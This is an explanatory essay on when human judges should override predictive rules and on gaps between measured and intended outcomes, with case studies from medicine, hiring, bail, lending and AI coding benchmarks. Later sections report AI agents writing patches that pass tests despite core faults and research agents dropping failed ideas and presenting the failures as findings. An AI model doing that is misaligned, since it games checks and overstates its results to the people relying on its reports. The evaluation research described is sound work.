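In Meehl's best-known example, the human judge does better than the rule. A rule based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema on Friday. An observer then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the rule, but its designers were not at fault for leaving out broken legs, because too few filmgoers break one for the data to show the effect.

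A broken leg is easy to verify, and it will almost certainly keep someone from going to the cinema. A psychiatrist who expects a patient's buried anger to make him miss work is less sure that the anger exists, and much less sure that it will have that effect. Meehl worried that experts would trust such hunches as much as they would a broken leg, so he wanted to check how well they had done when they departed from the rule.

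### When an override pays

Suppose a rule answers yes or no and is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. A judge overrides it in 100 cases and is right in 40 of them. This corrects 40 errors but introduces 60, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If the judge overrides only the 20 cases they feel surest about and is right in 15, accuracy rises to 81%. With two possible answers, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

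The judge who overrode 100 cases did know something about when the rule fails. The rule is wrong in 20% of all cases, so 100 random cases would have contained about 20 errors, and the judge's 100 contained 40. A judge can therefore be better than chance at spotting a rule's mistakes and still do harm by overruling it, because the rule was right in the other 60 cases.

The break-even point changes when some mistakes are worse than others. If a correct override gains G and a mistaken one loses L, an override is worth making when its chance of being right is greater than

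L / (G + L)

Suppose that sending home a patient who needs hospital treatment is nine times as bad as admitting one who doesn't:

| Rule's recommendation | Doctor's override | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | Admit | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Admit | Send home | 1 | 9 | 90% |

If all 100 of the doctor's overrides had been admissions, the 40 correct ones would have prevented 360 units of harm and the 60 mistaken ones would have added 60. The overrides would have been well worth making, even though they reduced accuracy. But the rule's designers can account for the same harms by setting it to admit anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. To improve on that rule with further admissions, the doctor has to find patients whose real risk is above 10% even though their recorded data put them below it.

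Short records can also mislead. A judge whose overrides are right half the time in the long run has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, but a 31% chance of getting at least 3 out of 4. A judge who overrides the rule only in real broken-leg cases will need a long time to build a convincing record.

### Comparing cases that look the same to the rule

Counting successful overrides doesn't reveal whether a judge has useful information but uses it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that does. Let X be the data available to an algorithm, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. They test the hypothesis

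Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

which means that for someone who already knows X, the expert's prediction carries no further information about the outcome. If the hypothesis is false, no algorithm that uses only X can capture everything the expert knows, however sophisticated it is.

The test works like this:

1. Pair up cases that have identical data, or as nearly identical as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
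3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real predictions beat almost all of the shuffled ones, the expert was using something that isn't in the data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each one. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease. Under guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely be sent home. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

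| Decision | Admitted | Correct overall | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The guideline cutoff was more accurate than the doctors and missed only slightly more patients. But the doctors did slightly better than the most cautious cutoff, and the most accurate cutoff would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. Whether the doctors were worse than the formula therefore depends partly on how much a missed patient matters.

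Alur and colleagues then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Most pairs were uninformative because both patients received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors admitted the right patient and sent the other home 42 times, and did the reverse twice. None of 1,000 shuffled versions of the decisions did as well.

The doctors therefore had information that wasn't in the formula. It might have been whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score. However, doctors' decisions can affect the outcomes, since only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and the data include patients who came back.

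### Choosing in advance where to ask an expert

A hospital also needs to know which patients to ask its doctors about. Exact pairs don't help much, because most patients have an almost unique combination of data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use a looser idea of cases that look the same. They start with a class of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use, then sort patients into groups within which none of those algorithms can predict the outcome much better than chance. Formally, for every algorithm f in the class, the predictions and outcomes within a group must satisfy

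|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number.

Within each group, the method fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the expert's opinion alone. If the opinion had no relation to past outcomes in a group, that group's formula gives it no weight. A new patient's group depends only on recorded data, so the hospital can tell whether a doctor's opinion is likely to help before asking for it.

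Suppose half the patients in a group of 100 are ill and no algorithm can tell which. The best prediction for everyone is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. A doctor judges 50 patients to be ill and is right about 35. Predicting 70% for those 50 patients and 30% for the rest lowers the score by 0.04, to 0.21. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any algorithm in the class is at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² minus a margin of 2α, where Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the human's prediction. Here the covariance is 0.10, so the bound before subtracting the margin is also 0.04.

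One test of the method used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms overall. But for 148 patients, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung. Because these predictions were the same for everyone in that group, they had no relation to which patients actually had the condition, while the radiologists' opinions did.

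Letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms would still have achieved little. The percentages that Alur and colleagues report imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't, which gives these counts:

| | Overrides (answered "no") | Correct overrides | Correct diagnoses out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | | | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 | 97 |
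| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 | 107 |

Two of the three radiologists left the accuracy of the diagnoses about the same, and the third lowered it. Their opinions were more useful as evidence than as final diagnoses. In this group, a "no" from the first radiologist lowered the chance of a collapsed lung from 72% to 49%, which might justify another scan but is not enough to rule the condition out.

These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from reading the images differently, not from meeting the patients. A better algorithm might learn to do the same. The diagnosis counted as correct was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so the study could not detect mistakes that radiologists tend to share.

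In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), Alur, Laine and colleagues returned to the emergency patients and sorted them into seven groups. On 724 patients set aside for testing, adding the doctors' opinions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could easily be chance. They then considered policies that, for each group, admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy automated 86% of decisions and left the rest to doctors, all in the single group where their judgment seemed most useful. Among patients who didn't need hospital care, it cut the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%.

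The policy also admitted only 97.4% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and guidelines call for at least 99%. About 42% of patients needed care, so for every 1,000 patients the policy would make about 136 fewer unnecessary admissions than the doctors and miss about ten more people who needed care. It would be an improvement only if missing someone were less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The real trade-off may be somewhat worse, because Alur and colleagues picked this policy from 2,187 candidates after seeing their results on the test patients.

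### Managers who overrule a hiring test

These medical studies analysed decisions that doctors had already made. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers who saw a formula's rating before they decided. The managers worked at fifteen firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers were supposed to take the rating into account but could hire whomever they liked.

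The firms cared a lot about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, but managers still often overruled it. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job, and the average manager made about a fifth of the possible exceptions.

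Workers stayed about 6% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, after accounting for differences in location and applicant quality. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

A more direct check compared applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could have been due to chance. The managers seem to have been clearly wrong to hire reds ahead of greens or yellows, but it is unclear whether they were wrong to hire yellows ahead of greens.

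Managers might have been choosing workers who would leave sooner but produce more, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the firms that recorded output per hour. A weakness of the study is that the data don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down, although the result held when there were plenty of green applicants. The work was also simple and solitary, and the managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite other research in which human reviewers of scientific proposals added valuable information beyond what was in the applicants' CVs and publication counts.

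Much of what a hiring manager knows beyond the test comes from interviews. In experiments that Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson published in 2013, students predicted other students' grades, sometimes after an unstructured interview, where the interviewer asks whatever they like. The interviews made the predictions worse. In one version, the interviewees secretly chose their answers at random, and the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions, so people can apparently see a reason to override a rule even in random answers.

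### Judges who overrule a risk score

US judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often receive a formula's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could estimate this risk much better than judges working alone.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a difficulty with such comparisons. A researcher can find out whether a released defendant came to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. If a judge jails someone with a low risk score, no later event can show that the judge was wrong, so a simple count of correct overrides can't include overrides of this kind. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by starting with the defendants whom lenient judges had released. They removed the riskiest from this group, as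 ranked by the algorithm, until the share still free matched the share that stricter judges released. They then compared how the two sets of released defendants behaved. This works because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used similar random assignment to study judges who could see a risk score and override it. They projected from judges who released different shares of the defendants below each risk cutoff to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if all had been released. This let them compare each judge with the score at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely more lenient wouldn't look less accurate.

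Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The two sets of judges overrode the score about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues then built a model of each set's decisions from the recorded data, much as Goldberg had done. All the judges saw defendants in person, but only the better ones learned anything useful from it. They outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

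The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people among later defendants, and misconduct didn't fall. In a survey, they put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges were more interested in mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

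Parole boards have a better record in Ilyana Kuziemko's 2013 study of prisons in Georgia. The boards tended to set longer stays for prisoners who were more likely to reoffend. When the state abolished parole for some offenders, those prisoners broke more rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more often. But the study compared parole with fixed sentences, which take no account of how a prisoner's risk changes. It shows that discretion can be better than ignoring that information, but not that a board would beat a formula like Burgess's.

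### Lenders who adjust a credit score

Lending provides some of the best evidence for limited discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company that supplies lenders with machine-generated credit scores. They gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgment, so these lenders could start from the machine's score instead of weighing all the evidence again. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that when lenders departed from the recommended credit line, larger falls in late payments and bigger sales orders followed.

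By contrast, when people made the whole decision, their loans performed worse than machine-underwritten ones, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The article covers an experiment in which a large car-loan company randomly assigned 2 million applications to automatic or human underwriting, which Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied in *Rise of the Machines*. Similarly, in a University of Chicago dissertation on small business loans, Liu found that a model was substantially better than loan officers at using "hard" information, such as accounts and demographic data. Any advantage the officers had must therefore have come from "soft" information that nobody had recorded.

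*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers who could override an AI model's recommendations added more to profits when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when prompted to question an AI system's advice (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

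### Why some overrides succeed

Private information seems necessary for a good override, but it isn't sufficient. The hiring managers had interviews and the weaker bail judges saw defendants in person, yet both groups made worse decisions than the formula. The successful judges and lenders appear to have used facts with a plausible link to the outcome, such as a defendant's drug problem, and ignored vivid details that predicted little. Those facts are similar to the broken leg in Meehl's example, though less decisive.

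Limiting what a judge can change also helps. The lenders adjusted a score, and the most promising hospital policy consulted doctors about one group of patients in seven. Capping the number of overrides is a cruder remedy. Frequent overriders did worse in the hiring study, but the best and worst bail judges overrode equally often, so a cap would have restricted both. An organisation that keeps each person's record can give more discretion to those with good records.

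AI developers could evaluate code reviewers the same way. They could pair patches for similar tasks that had passed the same tests and earned the same rubric scores, then ask reviewers which patch in each pair was better. They would merge both patches into test versions of the software and count the bugs each one later caused. If the preferred patches caused fewer bugs, the reviewers would be adding information that the tests and rubric missed. If not, their preferences would be no reason to distrust the tests as predictors of bugs.

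Warnings before a release are harder to score. The testers who thought that OpenAI's GPT-4o update seemed slightly off were right, but one success is little evidence of how often such feelings are right. OpenAI could record every warning and check what happened after launch. But when a company heeds a warning and holds a model back, nobody finds out what the model would have done, just as nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Releasing the model to a small group would supply some of the missing outcomes, but even that could be too dangerous if the testers feared something catastrophic.

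## Does the measured outcome stand for what is wanted?

Counting the bugs that two patches cause would show which reviewer predicted bugs better, but a project's maintainers may want more from a patch than few bugs. The studies of doctors, managers and bail judges took an outcome as given and compared predictions of it. A developer who uses an outcome as a reward also needs to know the size of the proxy gap between that outcome and the aim.

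Suppose Y is the true value of a piece of work to the people who want it, M is the measured result, and p is a formula's prediction of M. The formula's error about the true value has two parts:

p − Y = (p − M) + (M − Y)

Better prediction reduces only the first part of the error. The second part, the proxy gap, stays the same however accurate the formula becomes. The total error can even grow. Suppose a patch is worth 60 points out of 100 to a project but passes every test, so it scores 100. A formula that predicts 90 is wrong about the patch's value by 30 points, while one that predicts the score perfectly is wrong by 40.

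### More data about the wrong outcome

The same thing can happen on average over many cases, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but their formulas learn from arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. In this invented example, two areas each have equal numbers of frequent and occasional offenders:

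| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of arrest for a frequent offender | 80% | 40% |
| Yearly chance of arrest for an occasional offender | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that someone arrested last year is a frequent offender | 67% | 80% |
| Chance that someone arrested last year is arrested again this year | 67% | 34% |

A formula that includes the area will correctly predict that the person from the heavily policed area is about twice as likely to be arrested again. But the person from the other area is more likely to be a frequent offender, because occasional offenders there seldom get caught. A formula that left out the area would predict arrests less well, but it would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth about their behaviour.

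Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out a fact if, given the other facts in the formula, it is associated with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Usually nobody has recorded the true outcome, so developers have to work out how the measurement came about. If the measurement differs from the true outcome only by random error, extra information helps as usual.

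### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The gap between what is measured and what is wanted is unusually easy to see in coding, because a maintainer can look at a patch that passed its tests and decide whether to merge it (add it to the main code). In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a small trial with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and thought none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core function that the programmers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had needed for a whole task.

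Those reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and they knew that an AI had written the patches. For its larger study in March 2026, METR used four active maintainers and hid each patch's origin from them. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed patches for 95 tasks, working on GitHub as they normally do.

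The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Five models wrote the 296 AI patches, of which 265 passed the benchmark's tests. Nobody had told the agents to write tests, so METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones, which helped the AI patches. In its main results, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would reject.

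After correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that the models' average pass rate on the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge their patches. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so these differences may reflect the reviewers as much as the projects. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing over time.

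METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but a forecaster who relied on the test-based figure would overestimate the maintainer-based one about sixfold.

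The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed despite faults in their core function. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

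These reasons call for different remedies. If a passing patch breaks other code, the tests missed a fault in the software's behaviour, and better tests could catch it. But tests may measure behaviour accurately and still pass a clumsy patch. Closing that part of the gap means measuring something other than behaviour, as rubrics built from maintainers' merge standards are meant to do.

One can also doubt the maintainers' standard. METR notes that open-source projects may change what they accept as AI systems write and review more of the code. If an AI system maintained a project by itself, tidy documentation might matter less, though METR thinks such qualities will probably remain useful as projects grow. Merge decisions reflect what today's maintainers want better than tests do, but they are still a proxy for how well the software will serve its users.

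### How much of the gap is noise?

A maintainer might reject a good patch because of mood or personal taste. To find out how often this happened, METR included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, though they rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable.

METR corrects for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get a corrected rate of 50%. METR reports a gap of 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it, which implies roughly these averages for the five models:

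| | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge, after correction | 33% |

By this estimate, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge, which METR's summary rounds to "roughly half".

The correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept one bad patch in ten by mistake, the share of passing patches that fall short rises to about 49%. The control group has only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the 55% rate and about 30 at the 81% rate, so maintainers' inconsistency makes the size of the gap uncertain but doesn't fully explain it.

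The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and METR warns that more recent models might perform differently. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the software company Tessl cited evidence from everyday use in *Position*, a June 2026 paper on coding benchmarks. Across 456,000 patches that AI agents had submitted to 61,000 projects, acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while leading scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. This comparison is looser than METR's because the tasks were different and a project may reject a good patch if its maintainers don't want the feature.

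### Tests that reject good work

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task. That is reassuring, but METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, and even in a random sample of 27 tasks, one error would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

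OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found this kind of error much more often in the same benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problems they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

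In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the task description. For one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

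The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. Its 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and a faulty test doesn't reject every valid patch. But the audit shows that failures on the hardest remaining tasks can be due more to faulty tests than to the model's lack of ability.

Strict tests can also reward memory instead of programming skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled programmer without that information about the original fix would probably have failed.

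In its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that some tests were too lenient and others too strict. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose inadequate test coverage as the main problem, while a review led by AI agents had identified it in only 4.1%. Correcting one error can easily make the other worse. A maintainer who adds a test for every detail of the ideal patch will catch more bad work but also reject more good work that takes a different approach.

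Gorinova and colleagues suggest testing behaviour that every good solution should share instead of comparing each patch with a single original. For the diagram tool, that would mean checking the diagram and ignoring the function's name. They admit that stating what software should do without dictating how is the hardest open problem in evaluating coding agents.

In these audits, people overruled the tests themselves, not just the results for particular patches. This is usually a better use of an expert's time, because an engineer who notices the unnecessary function name can correct the test once for every later solution. Overriding each result would leave the fault in the reward.

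### Predicting cost instead of illness

A measure can also mislead when it is recorded correctly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial formula that American health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, formulas like it score about 200 million people a year.

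The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. The formula used each patient's insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost the following year. Sick people generally cost more to treat, and costs are easy to look up. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the programme automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider whether their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile would benefit.

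Judged by its own target, the formula was fair. It predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem. But the same cost meant different things in the two groups:

| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
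| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to unequal access to care, which meant less money was spent on equally ill Black patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing that disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

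Predicting costs more accurately would have preserved this error. The doctors' discretion doesn't seem to have corrected it either, because Black patients made up only 18.2% of the people in the programme. A better remedy is to choose another target, such as the number of chronic conditions. That target is also incomplete, since a condition appears in the records only after someone has diagnosed it, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

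### Learning from experts where they agree

The hospital could use diagnoses instead of costs. Where no such alternative exists, the best record of what people wanted may be the decisions experts made in earlier cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga et al., 2021) proposes learning from those decisions in cases where experts agree and from measured outcomes in the rest.

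Usually only one expert handles each case, so nobody can see directly whether others would have agreed. The method estimates it:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the facts of each case.
2. For each case, estimate how much every expert's past decisions affect the model's prediction. A statistical tool called an influence function does this by calculating how the prediction would change if some of the training data counted slightly less.
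3. Treat the experts as consistent if the model is confident and the decisions of many experts support its prediction. If the prediction depends on one or two people, or experts pull it in opposite directions, treat them as inconsistent.
4. Label the consistent cases with the experts' decision and the others with the measured outcome.
5. Train the final model on these combined labels.

Applied to patches, the method might produce labels like these:

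| Patch | Reviewers | Tests | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies forty lines from elsewhere in the project | Consistently reject | Pass | Bad |
| Uses an unusual but short method | Disagree | Pass | Good |
| Crashes on an empty file | Disagree | Fail | Bad |
| Looks tidy but crashes on Windows | Consistently accept | Fail | Good |

In the first row, the reviewers' agreement provides a standard that the tests don't cover. In the second row, the label doesn't account for a difference in taste.

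De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method in simulations of a clinical setting and on real child welfare records. In the published version, they report that combined labels gave better predictions than either outcomes or expert decisions alone. The child welfare result is harder to interpret, since real records don't show what the staff should have decided.

Agreement among experts suggests that their decisions contain little noise, but experts can agree because they are all making the same mistake. In the last row of the patch table, for example, reviewers who all use Macs might agree that the tidy patch is fine, and the method would then discard the one signal that had found the fault. If all the experts had the same bias, their biased decisions would become the training labels.

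A developer could reduce this risk by limiting what the experts' agreement can overrule. Reviewers have good grounds to reject a patch because it contains copied code, even if no test checks for that, but much weaker grounds to accept a patch that crashes. If they think a failing test is at fault, as it was for the diagram tool, they can say what is wrong with it and let someone else check. This safeguard works only where the measure observes the failure directly. It would not have helped with the health programme, where costs were recorded accurately but were the wrong thing to measure.

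### Completed research that the experts rejected

In research, even a reasonable proxy is hard to find. AI agents have beaten human results on research tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster. But no program can check whether a paper has answered an open question well. Peer review is the usual substitute, and it is erratic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewing by sending a set of papers to two committees. Each time, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

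In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. They asked members of the original teams, who knew the questions unusually well, to review the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credits for experiments.

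The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, with code to reproduce every result. People helped with some logistics, fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Both projects would have scored high on a checklist of completed steps.

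The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their main complaint was that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original teams, but tested them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. When the tests failed, they dropped the ideas and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called the step from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that none could work "a huge leap". The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

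Some of the faults would have been easy to measure. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them for that without a review. But cutting them to nine pages would not have made either paper good, and probably no simple count would have caught the weak reasoning.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and they plan to test newer models. They also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. The more of the work is improving a known score, the less this proxy gap matters for forecasts of AI progress.

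The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism, and these raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and gave too much weight to one lenient reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. Their own built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues consider whether a reviewer like that could supply a reward for training better researchers. The built-in reviewer agreed with the human experts both times, but a program that rejected every paper would have agreed too, so a developer would first have to test it on papers that deserve acceptance.

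## How noisy and how biased are the people who judge?

When a measured outcome misses what people want, a developer can ask people directly, but their verdicts contain errors too. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged. Adding more judges would help reduce noise, the errors that differ from judge to judge, but not bias, the errors that judges share.

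### What averaging removes

Suppose n judges rate an answer that has some true value. As a group, they overrate answers of that kind (flattering ones, say) by an amount b. Each judge also makes a further error that varies from answer to answer, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two judges' further errors is r. If a developer averages the n ratings, the expected squared error is

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

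The second term comes from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then dividing by n². When r is zero, it shrinks to σ²/n and a large panel almost eliminates it. But judges often trip over the same things. If several reviewers miss the same hidden bug, their errors on that patch are correlated, and averaging can't remove what they have in common. This is how much of a single judge's variance remains:

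| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% |

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses a version of this formula and also converts it into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). When r is 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.3.

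Adding judges does not change the bias b. On a 100-point scale with b at 5 and σ at 10, one judge has an expected squared error of 125. Ten judges reduce it to 62, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 55.

Researchers have measured r for panels of AI judges, which often stand in for people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r averaged 0.39, so the nine judges provided only as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), r averaged 0.21 and ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it looked. Choosing judges from different model families didn't eliminate the shared errors.

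### How often experts agree

People's agreement with each other is easier to measure than their errors, because it doesn't require a right answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each of the 5,651 pairs. The researchers had already filtered out the weaker reports, so these were hard choices. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

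Agreement also varied by subject. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, so two experts agreed on roughly 75% of the pairs in law and regulation and roughly 67% in the arts.

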